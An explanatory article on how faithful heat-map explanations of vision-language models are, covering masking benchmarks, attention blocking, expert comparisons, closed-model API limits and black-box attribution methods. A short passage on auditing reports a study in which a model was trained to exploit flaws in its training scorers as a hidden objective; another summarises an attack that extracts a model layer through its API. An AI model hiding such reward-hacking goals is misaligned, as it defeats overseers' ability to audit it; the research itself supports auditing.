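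They illustrate this with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They treat a hand-drawn box around the racket as the perfect map, and the model's confidence hardly changes as the test removes the patches inside it. But the box shows where the racket is, which may not be what the model used. If the model answered from the wording alone, the flat confidence curve was correct and the box was an unfaithful map. The curve would also be flat if the model used the photo but could have answered without it. Deleting image patches can show that the model needs certain patches when it also has the text, but a flat curve is only weak evidence against the map.

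### A benchmark based on synergy

Ky and colleagues then tested eight methods and a random ranking on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a small InternVL model. (The small model is InternVL-3.5-2B in their main text but InternVL2-2B in their list of downloaded models.) They used every question in three datasets that limit how well a model can do from text alone. RePOPE asks whether an object is in a photo, and CVBench and MMStar are multiple choice. They masked image patches by blurring them heavily, and words in the question by replacing them with padding tokens. Blurred patches look less strange than black squares, but they keep the overall colours. A masked brown dog would leave a brown smudge, which might be enough for the model to answer "No".

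They ranked the methods once by masking images and once by masking text, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was −0.06 over all the data. It was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar, but with so few methods to rank, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Ky and colleagues conclude that tests on one modality stop working when image and text overlap. The image and text tests might also disagree because a method ranks patches well and words badly. In Ky and colleagues' full results for Qwen2.5-VL, every method and the random ranking had a combined image score between −0.005 and 0.008 on all three datasets. Masking the image therefore could not separate good maps from bad ones for this model, and the order of the methods was close to noise. The differences were larger for LLaVA-1.5. On RePOPE,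 rollout scored 0.141, the random ranking 0.003 and Grad-CAM −0.108, so the patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest supported the answer less than randomly chosen ones did.

As an alternative, they apply the interaction formula to the highlighted parts. With T_k as the top-scoring fraction k of the question's words, they calculate two values at each step:

syn_del(k) = f(I without I_k, T without T_k) − f(I without I_k, T) − f(I, T without T_k) + f(I, T)

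syn_ins(k) = f(only I_k, only T_k) − f(only I_k, no text) − f(no image, only T_k) + f(no image, no text)

The first measures the interaction between the highlighted patches and words while everything else stays visible, and the second measures it while everything else is masked. The final score averages both over all the steps. If an answer needs one patch and one word together, a map scores close to 1 if it ranks them first and close to 0 if it ranks them last.

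To check this shortcut, Ky and colleagues compared it with the Shapley interaction index, which averages the interaction between two parts over different combinations of the other parts. The index can't be calculated exactly for roughly 2,000 patches and tokens, so they divided each input into eight groups: the highlighted patches, the highlighted words and six bundles of everything else. On 200 examples, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.92, and the shortcut took 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 for the index. This is good evidence that two contexts can replace many. But because both calculations use the same groups, the comparison can't show whether the interaction between whole groups reflects the interactions between single patches and words.

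The results below show each method's gain over random, estimated with a regression that separates the method's effect from differences between models, datasets and questions. The input × gradient method multiplies each input value by its gradient.

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.14 | 0.028 |
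| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method | 0.099 | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| Input × gradient | 0.090 | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 0.12 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| Random ranking | 0.073 | 0.10 | 0 |

The three attention-based methods did best, Grad-CAM was well behind them, and LLaVA-CAM and TAM, the two methods designed for vision-language models, came last. Ky and colleagues suspect that these two behave like object detectors that favour whatever stands out. For a question about how many scarves were in a photo, both mostly highlighted a bright red mat and a person's torso.

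However, all the gains are small. The largest is less than a quarter of the standard deviation, so it gives little assurance about the map for any one question. Even a random ranking scores 0.073, because the score at the last step doesn't depend on the map. By then the test has masked or restored everything, so the score is the interaction between the whole image and the whole question. Scores depended more on the model than on the method. On MMStar, random rankings for InternVL scored 0.172, more than twice the best method's score for Qwen2.5-VL.

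The ranking of the methods also depends on the dataset. Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method had the largest gain on CVBench and MMStar (about 0.04 on each), but on RePOPE it gained 0.013, less than Grad-CAM's 0.016. Some of the methods also ran in unusual or weakened forms. Grad-CAM used layer 7 of the model, Integrated Gradients approximated its path with only five steps, and AttnLRP ran without a rule that its designers recommend for image encoders, because the rule caused numerical errors. The table therefore compares these particular versions on small models.

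Rollout ranked second even though it gives the same map for "Yes" and "No" and cannot show which word interacted with which patch. A good score is therefore limited evidence, because it tests only whether the top patches and the top words, as two groups, support the model's answer more together than separately.

The score also does not solve the problem of redundancy. In the toy model where either part suffices, the interaction is −1, so syn_del and syn_ins are both −1 for a perfect map, which ranks both parts first. A useless map that ranks both parts last scores 0 at every step but the final one, so it scores higher than the perfect map. A high score can establish that a map highlights parts that work together, but a low score may mean either that the map is wrong or that it correctly highlights overlapping evidence.

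### Blocking attention between image and text

Masking the input shows which parts matter, but not how their information reaches the answer. *Attention blocking*, also known as attention knockout, tests this. Researchers set the attention scores between two chosen groups of tokens to minus infinity just before the softmax step, which makes the attention weights between them zero. They measure how much the probability of the answer changes.

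Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this with four models from the LLaVA series. They used six types of question, with about 920 examples of each on average, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. In each run they blocked one route in nine neighbouring layers. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

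| Blocked route | Where blocking had most effect | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to last token | No clear place | Negligible for most question types |
| Question to last token | Middle layers | Up to about 30% for questions such as "wood or metal?" |
| Image to question | First five layers or so | About 60% on average |
| Image to question | Around layer 10 | About 21% on average for four types, less for the other two |

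Information from the image therefore reaches the answer mainly through the question's tokens. The most common attention map shows the last token's weights over the patches, which Zhang and colleagues found could be removed with hardly any effect on the model's answer. A map of the weights from the question's words to the patches, taken from the earlier layers, would be closer to the route that mattered, though Zhang and colleagues did not compare this route with any heat maps. Rollout and AttnLRP also follow indirect routes, which may be one reason they did better in Ky and colleagues' benchmark.

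Zhang and colleagues also blocked the patches containing the objects in the question and the remaining patches in separate tests. Blocking the patches without the objects caused most of the early fall, and blocking the patches with them caused most of the later one. So for a question about a dog, a map that highlights only the dog would leave out the patches with the larger total effect, although there are usually many more of those patches. The later fall was smallest for questions that compare two objects or combine them logically, which are the types most like "Are both dogs white?"

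The same route appears with sound and video. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) applied attention blocking to Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which takes both. It reports that stopping the question from drawing on the video and audio caused large falls in the middle layers, while stopping the last token from doing so changed almost nothing. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) measured the information in LLaVA-1.5-7B's layers and found a related pattern. Information specific to the image declined through the layers, and information specific to the language side rose sharply near the end. A map of late-layer attention to image patches would miss any image information that had already moved into the text.

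*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares attention with influence more directly. Across several models, it found no significant correlation between how much weight a head put on the image and how much that head contributed to the answer. Blocking text tokens one at a time had a noticeable effect only for the final token and the tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the question's words are important. One possible reason is that several words hold similar information, so the model can do without any one of them but not all of them.

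Blocking the direct route from the image to the last token has little effect while the route through the question is open, so the direct route is unnecessary in that case, but the model might still use it in normal operation. Blocking also changes more than the chosen route, because softmax redistributes the lost weight to other tokens. In one example from *VisiPruner* (2025), removing the image's attention sinks moved about 95% of their weight to sinks in the text. That is probably harmless, since sinks pass on little information, but a shift of weight to an informative word could by itself change the answer.

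Other experiments intervene on single patches or activations. *Where To Look?* (2026) applied causal tracing, which measures how individual activations affect the output, to CLIP's image encoder. For 100 pairs of an image and a description, such as "the lady with the blue shirt", it compared each token's effect on the similarity score with how much its patch overlapped the described object, and found a correlation of 0.062. Some of the most influential tokens did not overlap the object at all, which is consistent with encoders storing information about the whole scene in background patches. A map that highlighted only the lady would look right but leave out much of what determined the score.

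*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* found almost no correlation between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct (0.001 over 3,090 examples). Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points. This drop supports the map only to the extent that it exceeds the drop that masking a random 30% would cause, since losing almost a third of a photo is likely to lower accuracy anyway.

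### Attention and masking in speech-to-text models

Speech-to-text models offer a simpler comparison because their only input is a recording, with no question that could give the answer away. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared two kinds of map for these models. One showed the cross-attention weights from each output word to each moment of the recording. The other came from masking random parts of the sound 20,000 times and measuring how much the model's probabilities for each word changed.

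The correlation between them, with weights averaged over all heads and layers, was between 0.49 and 0.63, depending on the model, the language and whether the task was to transcribe or translate. Single heads were less reliable. In the last layer of the smallest model, their correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, while averaging the eight heads gave 0.59. In the first layer, averaging gave only 0.11. For these models at least, averaging all the heads is a better choice than picking one because its map looks sensible.

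Some of the mismatch arose because cross-attention reads the encoder's output, where each vector already contains information from other moments. To measure this effect, Papi and colleagues repeated the masking on the encoder's output vectors instead of the sound, and the correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.75. A considerable gap remained even for the vectors that the decoder attends to. This is consistent with the earlier point that the weights leave out the value vectors and everything after the attention step.

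The square of a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other predicts. Here that share is about 24 to 40% for the sound and 27 to 56% for the encoder's output. The paper's title and abstract present the correlations as showing that cross-attention captures about half of what matters in the input, but a correlation of 0.5 does not mean that one map contains half of the other.

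Papi and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which removed the highest-scoring moments first and measured the errors in the transcript. Attention scored 41.2, on a scale where higher is better. The masking map scored 52.9 when they reduced it to the same time steps as attention, and 91.3 at full resolution. The fair comparison is with 52.9, because attention weights contain no information about frequencies. A map made by masking also has an advantage in a test that masks. Attention is more practical because the model computes it anyway, whereas the masking maps took about 27 hours of computing for the smallest model and about a week for the largest.

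### Comparing maps with experts' drawings

Researchers often evaluate maps in medicine by checking whether they highlight what a specialist would. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) had two radiologists outline the signs of ten conditions on chest X-rays, then compared these outlines with maps from seven methods and with the outlines of three other radiologists. The models were convolutional networks that took only the X-ray as input.

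Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference outlines averaged about a quarter lower than the other radiologists'. It did worst on small or complicated shapes. Its overlap was 76% below the radiologists' for lung lesions, but 56% above theirs for consolidation, where fluid fills part of the lung. The network recognised support devices very well (0.969 on a measure where 1 is perfect), but the map's overlap with them was only 0.163 out of 1.

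Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the model or the map causes such a mismatch. A faithful map would overlap poorly if the network recognised the devices from only a part of them, just as a model can recognise a train by its tracks. A test like this therefore shows only whether a map can be used to locate a disease.

The choice of cases can also make the maps look better. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, but all 100 maps came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly. These ratings can't show whether a map would help a doctor notice that the model had made a mistake.

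*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) combines comparisons of this kind with masking to evaluate medical models that take images and text. It first checks whether a map overlaps with the marked abnormality more than with shifted or random boxes. It then compares the map with radiologists' outlines. Finally, it covers each of 256 squares of the image in turn to see whether those that are bright on the map affect the answer. Every vision-language model in the evaluation failed at least one test. Classifiers trained only on chest X-rays passed all three, so the tests are not impossibly strict.

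### Do the maps help people?

A map can also be useful by helping people predict what the model will do. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* with 280 online workers and a 2016 model that chose from 1,000 fixed answers. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images. Some guessed whether the model would answer correctly, and others guessed its exact answer.

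Workers who saw the model's actual result after each of the first 50 images were 13 percentage points better at predicting its failures on the next 50 than workers who did not. Accuracy at predicting the model's exact answers rose from 21% to 51%. Attention maps, Grad-CAM maps and the model's confidence in its top five answers made no statistically significant difference, with or without this feedback.

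The maps contained some relevant information. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and ordinary image features. The workers apparently couldn't extract this information by looking. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. Their study shows that a map can contain information about a model without helping people predict the model's behavior. It covers one old model and seven questions, so it doesn't rule out that people could learn more from maps of newer models.

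Later studies with doctors have had mixed results. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), radiologists looked for collapsed lungs on X-rays alongside a vision transformer's predictions, first without a map and then with one. Grad-CAM maps did not improve their accuracy. Attention-based maps raised the share of collapsed lungs they found from 61% to 64%, a difference of only three cases out of 135. The radiologists also saw artificial maps based on the correct outlines, and rated them useful in only 19 of the 30 cases where the model had correctly found a collapsed lung. Even an ideal map may not add much for a specialist who can already see the problem.

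*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much larger benefit. Three radiologists read 912 lung scans without Grad-CAM and then again with it. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster. But the maps always came second, so the radiologists may have improved partly because they had seen the scans before. A fairer comparison would vary the order or give the maps to a separate group.

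Trust is easier to influence than accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with greater trust, one was inconclusive, and two found little or no effect. More trust is an improvement only when the model's answer is right, and a plausible map could increase trust in a wrong answer just as well.

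*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports a user study in which people could tell a document-reading model's right answers from its wrong ones. They could often work out the correct answer from the model's explanations alone, and they said they would double-check an answer even when the evidence looked strong. This model produces the regions it presents as evidence as part of its prediction, so the result doesn't carry over to attention maps or Grad-CAM, which are computed for models that were never trained to explain themselves.

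## Why do these methods need the weights, and what do closed models reveal instead?

Nearly all the heat maps so far came from models that researchers could run on their own computers. With a closed model, the user sends the photo of the dogs and the question to a company's servers through an API (application programming interface), which accepts requests from other programs, and gets back the answer "No". Which methods still work depends on what else the company sends back.

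In the table, "output scores" are the model's raw scores or probabilities for possible answers.

| Methods | Attention weights | Other activations | Gradients | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps and rollout | Yes | No | No | No |
| Attention scaled by value vectors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Grad-CAM and HiResCAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
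| Integrated Gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attention blocking | Yes, and must change them | No | No | Yes |
| Masking, measured by probabilities | No | No | No | Yes |
| Masking, measured by written answers | No | No | No | No, text is enough |

AttnLRP also needs the weights themselves, because its rules distribute relevance through each layer's own calculation. Only the last two rows are black-box methods.

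### Why a reply doesn't reveal the internals

Many different calculations lead to the same reply. In the earlier example, the brown dog had an attention weight of 0.1 and added 0.2 to the score for "No". It would also add 0.2 if its weight were 0.4 and its value vector added only 0.5 at full weight. The attention map would then highlight the dog four times as strongly, but the output would be the same.

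Gradients are out of reach for another reason, which is that text changes in jumps. If darkening a pixel slightly lowers the probability of "No" from 0.900 to 0.899, the model will most likely still answer "No", and the pixel appears to have no effect. An API that returned exact probabilities would allow an estimate of the gradient for each input value x_i:

∂f/∂x_i ≈ (f(x + ε e_i) − f(x)) / ε

Here f is the probability of "No", ε is a small change and e_i applies it to value i alone. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the whole gradient would take 150,529 queries. Common image files also store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which limits how small ε can be. Even then, this would give only the gradient with respect to the pixels. Grad-CAM needs the gradient with respect to activations in a late layer, which an outsider can neither see nor change individually.

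### What the internal numbers would give away

A company could return these numbers with each reply, but some of them would reveal the model's weights. In a standard language model, the raw score for "No" is the dot product of the last token's final vector h and a list of weights u. The gradient of that score with respect to h is u, so a service that returned the gradient would reveal part of the model in its first reply. Recovering u from activations would take more replies. Anyone who had the final vectors and raw scores from enough different prompts could find u by solving linear equations.

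Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that output scores alone can be enough to recover one layer of a model. A model may score 100,000 possible tokens, but it computes them all from a final vector with only a few thousand entries. The lists of scores for different prompts are therefore combinations of the same few thousand patterns. Counting the patterns gives the length of the vector, and the patterns themselves give the output layer's weights, up to a linear transformation. The API returned log probabilities for only the top few tokens, but it also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, so the researchers could move other tokens into the top few and work out their scores too.

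The attack cost less than $20 for each of two older OpenAI models, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The stolen layer was far too small a part of each model to run the model or draw a heat map.

Companies also worry about *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs. A list of probabilities gives the copying model more information than a single word does. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation for GPT-6.2, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Gradients are a further risk because an attacker could use them to work out how to change a photo, pixel by pixel, to push the model towards a chosen answer and get past a safeguard.

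### What the main services return

In July 2025, Google began to offer log probabilities for Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud service. These show how strongly the model favoured the chosen token and its top alternatives, but not how it arrived at those preferences. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) therefore exaggerated when it announced that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." The probabilities are still very useful for masking, because they can show that the model's probability for an answer fell from 0.9 to 0.6 even when the answer stayed the same.

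Google has since withdrawn log probabilities from newer models. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests for log probabilities from two Gemini models had worked until that day and then produced an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a fault or a decision, since the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. The reply on Google's developer forum was "WAI" ("working as intended"), with the explanation that 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. It gave no reason for the change and didn't mention Gemini 4.

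OpenAI's rule on log probabilities depends on *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also rules out log probabilities for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, don't accept "none" either. If the GPT-6 rule carries over, they don't return log probabilities.

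GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept "none", and the wording of the rule implies that they can then return log probabilities. All three take images, so masking with probabilities may still be possible for some of OpenAI's current models. But the results would show how the model answers without reasoning. With reasoning on, it might check each dog's colour separately and depend on the photo differently.

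A documented feature can also fail in practice. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested four OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when the user asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from its smaller version. If masking the brown dog changes the answer from "No" to "Yes", the new probability of "No" is visible only if the API lists these alternatives to the token the model chose.

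Anthropic has an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's models use Claude instead. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for log probabilities as "Ignored" and the corresponding field in the reply as "Always empty". The example code uses Claude Opus 5.5, and the page lists no exceptions for other Claude models, though it doesn't name Claude Fable 5.2. The interface is separate from Anthropic's native API, to which the page refers developers for some missing features, such as structured output, but not for log probabilities.

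Outsiders can generally expect only the written answer from the leading models of late 2026. Researchers can still turn answers into numbers, for example by counting how often the model gives each one.

### What happens between the photo and the answer

Even when researchers simply compare answers, they assume that the model received the photo as they sent it. Depending on the model and the chosen level of detail, OpenAI may shrink an image before cutting it into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. At "high" detail, GPT-6 Astra allows up to 2,500 patches. A photo of 2048 by 2048 pixels would need 64 × 64 = 4,096, so the API reduces it to 1600 by 1600, which needs 50 × 50 = 2,500.

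A square mask 64 pixels wide covers exactly two patches in each direction in the original photo, but the reduction shrinks it to 50 pixels, so its edges cut through patches and leave them partly visible. Cropping causes another problem. The API neither shrinks nor enlarges a 1024 by 1024 crop of the brown dog, so the model receives the dog in more detail than in the full photo. If the answer changes, the cause could be the missing surroundings or the added detail.

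Researchers can avoid both problems by sending photos small enough to need no resizing, keeping the dimensions constant and aligning masks with the 32-pixel grid. GPT-6 Astra also has an "original" setting that preserves the dimensions of all but extremely large images. The image detail setting has no effect in Anthropic's compatibility interface.

Resizing an image can also change how much a model reasons. In *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, Pola compared GPT-5.5's low-detail and automatic settings on a benchmark of questions about images. With low detail, the model reasoned 1.6 times as much as with the automatic setting, and its accuracy was 65.2% rather than 79.0%. Masking might have a similar effect, since a model shown a grey square over one of the dogs may spend its reasoning on the square.

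That reasoning is mostly hidden. OpenAI's models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before a visible answer. The API returns the number of these tokens but not their text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which discusses the older models o3 and o4-mini, gives safety as the company's reason for showing users only a summary.

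Hidden reasoning would limit what log probabilities mean even if the API returned them. Let x be the photo and question, and r one possible piece of reasoning. The overall probability of "No" is

P(No | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) P(No | x, r)

Suppose the reasoning concludes "No" in 70% of runs and "Yes" in the rest, and the model then gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "No" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. But the final word's log probability would correspond to about 0.99 in almost every run, because it would cover only the last step after one particular piece of reasoning. Access to the weights doesn't remove this problem, because the final word's attention may go mainly to the reasoning text. A map of its attention to the photo would then omit the earlier stage, when the model processed the dogs in the photo.

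The model also picks its tokens partly at random. The *temperature* setting controls how random this choice is, and at zero a model always picks the most probable token. OpenAI tells developers to remove this setting from GPT-6 requests whenever reasoning is on. Anthropic's compatibility interface accepts a temperature of zero but ignores the *seed*, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. A different answer after masking may therefore be due to chance, so researchers have to repeat their queries to find out.

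Other systems can also affect a closed model's replies. OpenAI runs classifiers that check the output of its GPT-5.6 models for misuse in cybersecurity and biology as the models write, and warns that these classifiers may pause or block legitimate requests. Someone who counts a blocked reply as a changed answer would attribute the classifier's decision to the model.

From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's API discards the model's earlier reasoning if a developer edits previous messages, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. Masking part of a photo from earlier in a conversation would therefore also remove the reasoning that followed it. Starting a new conversation for each masked version avoids this.

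Finally, the model behind a name can change. OpenAI offers *snapshots*, fixed versions of a model, so that its behaviour stays consistent. But it lists only one snapshot for *GPT-6 Astra*, called "gpt-6-astra", with no date to distinguish it from a later version. The name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI changed that model in August, October and November 2026.

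Even a small repair can make earlier results obsolete. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded their image understanding and recommended that developers who use images rerun their evaluations. Any masking results from those three days describe models with a faulty image encoder. Outsiders have no reliable way to detect a repair that a company doesn't announce.

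### How much access should auditors have?

Customers may have to accept these limits, but in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who check whether a model is safe need white-box access. Auditors can use gradients to search directly for inputs that make the model fail, which trial and error might miss. They can use activations to look for the cause of a failure, and they can train the model further to find abilities that its ordinary answers don't reveal. Casper and colleagues also ask for what they call outside-the-box access, such as information about the training data and the company's own test results.

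An experiment at Anthropic gives this some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not discover it. With so few teams, the result is suggestive at best. The fourth team also lacked the training data, so the experiment can't show how much access to the weights helped on its own.

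Companies have serious reasons not to share their weights. Weights are among their most valuable trade secrets, and a leaked copy can't be recalled. Every additional auditor with a copy is another target for thieves. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

However, an auditor can use the weights without possessing them. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which auditors run their own tools on a model but can't copy it, backed by secure facilities and legal agreements. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, shows that this is technically possible. Researchers send it code that reads or changes a model's activations, and the service runs the code on its own computers and returns the results (Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). It hosts open-weight models, so it doesn't show whether any company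 would be willing to adopt the method.

For heat maps, such an arrangement would reveal fairly little. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels of 14 by 14 cells, or 100,352 activations, with a gradient for each. Grad-CAM reduces these to a map of 196 numbers. A company could return only the map, but it would have to limit requests because many maps together might leak information about the weights.

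However, the auditor would have to choose the method, because a company that drew the maps itself could pick the most reassuring of the many versions of Grad-CAM. The auditor should therefore fix the layer, target and code in advance. The auditor also needs evidence that the tested model is the one customers use.

In practice, outside evaluators have often received more access than ordinary users but not the weights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes one such arrangement in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025). OpenAI let METR read reasoning that it hides from ordinary users and answered questions about how it had developed the model. METR could therefore examine one of the stages between question and answer without having the weights. On paper, the EU's AI Act goes further. Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose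 model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

Heat maps are only part of the case for white-box access, because they measure interactions between image and text poorly. An auditor would learn more about how a model combines the two by blocking attention between the photo and the question, which requires control of the model while it runs. Exact output scores, fixed sampling and a guaranteed model version would also help a great deal. Companies could give auditors these three things without releasing any weights, although Carlini and colleagues' attack is a reason to limit how many scores each auditor can collect.

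## How can a model be explained from its inputs and outputs alone?

To explain the answer "No" without access to the model's internals, one can send the model many altered versions of the photo and question and compare its replies. Most black-box methods follow the same steps:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as image regions and words.
2. Make versions of the input that mask some of the parts.
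3. Send each version to the model.
4. Turn each reply into one number, using a rule known as the value function.
5. Calculate a score for each part from these numbers.

The methods differ mainly in which parts they mask together and how much each masked version counts in the final calculation.

### Four ways to score the same replies

Suppose the parts are the white dog, the brown dog and the word "both", and everything else stays visible. Three parts give 2³ = 8 combinations. The model might give "No" these probabilities:

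| Visible parts | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| White dog | 0.2 |
| Brown dog | 0.8 |
| "both" | 0.5 |
| White dog, brown dog | 0.6 |
| White dog, "both" | 0.3 |
| Brown dog, "both" | 0.7 |
| All three | 0.9 |

*Occlusion* masks one part at a time and records how far the probability falls. The scores are 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 for the white dog, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for the brown dog and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for "both". Occlusion needs only n + 1 queries for n parts. But the scores add up to 1.1, and the three parts together raise the probability by only 0.4. Occlusion also gives redundant parts a score of zero, as in the earlier toy model where either part suffices.

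*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. They average each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could appear:

| Order | White dog | Brown dog | "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White dog, brown dog, "both" | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| White dog, "both", brown dog | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Brown dog, white dog, "both" | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Brown dog, "both", white dog | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
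| "both", white dog, brown dog | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0 |
| "both", brown dog, white dog | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−0.1** | **+0.4** | **+0.1** |

In the first row, the white dog changes the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the brown dog then raises it to 0.6, and "both" raises it to 0.9. For any number of parts, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs over all combinations without part i, |S| is the number of parts in S and v is the value function. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

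The three values add up to 0.4, the whole change from 0.5 to 0.9. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) lists this adding up as one of four properties that make Shapley values suitable for explanations. The others are that parts with equal contributions get equal scores, that a part that never changes the output gets zero, and that if two outputs are added together, each part's score for the total is the sum of its scores for the two outputs. Exact values require running the model on every combination of parts, and twenty parts have more than a million combinations, so in practice researchers use a random sample.

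*RISE*, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018 for images, applies many random masks and scores each location by the model's average output when it is visible. If the eight combinations above count equally, the averages are 0.75 for the brown dog, 0.6 for "both" and 0.5 for the white dog. Subtracting the average output when each part is masked gives 0.375, 0.075 and −0.125. RISE draws its masks on a coarse grid, so it doesn't have to identify objects first.

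*LIME*, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), fits a simple linear model to the replies. Let z_kj be 1 if masked version k shows part j and 0 if it doesn't, and let y_k be the model's output for that version. LIME finds the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_k π_k (y_k − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_kj)²

The weight π_k is larger for versions closer to the original input, and β_j is the score of part j. If all eight versions have equal weight, LIME gives the same differences as RISE, with −0.125 for the white dog. If only the original and the three versions with one part masked have any weight, it gives the occlusion scores, with +0.2 for the white dog. So the choice of weights determines whether the white dog counts for or against "No". Parcalabescu and Frank likewise criticise LIME because its results can vary greatly with the size of the neighbourhood. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of linear fit,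 but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

A negative score and a positive score for the white dog can both be correct, because its effect depends on what else is visible. Showing the white dog makes "No" more likely when the brown dog and the word "both" are already visible, but makes "Yes" more likely when it is shown alone. Occlusion measures only the effect in the full photo, while the other methods average it over several contexts.

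### Turning a written reply into a number

These calculations used probabilities, but most leading closed models return only text. For these models, the simplest value function is an *exact match*, which is 1 if the answer is "No" and 0 otherwise. If the model always picks the more likely answer, masking the brown dog changes the answer to "Yes", but masking the white dog or "both" does not. Occlusion would give the brown dog a score of 1 and the other two parts 0. Exact match suits yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but it misses any change in probability too small to switch the answer.

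Another option is to send each version several times and measure the *share of replies* whose answer is "No". Unlike the log probability of the final word, this estimates the overall probability across all the ways the model might reason before it answers. But it takes many queries to get a precise estimate. With m replies and a true probability of p, the typical error is √(p(1 − p)/m). For a probability of 0.6, that is about 0.11 with 20 replies and 0.05 with 100. At 100 replies each, the eight versions above would take 800 queries. The method also fails if the model always gives the same reply to the same input.

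Prompting the model for its confidence from 0 to 100 takes only one query to get a graded number. But the model generates that number as text, and it may not match how often the model would output "No". Adding the request also changes the prompt being tested.

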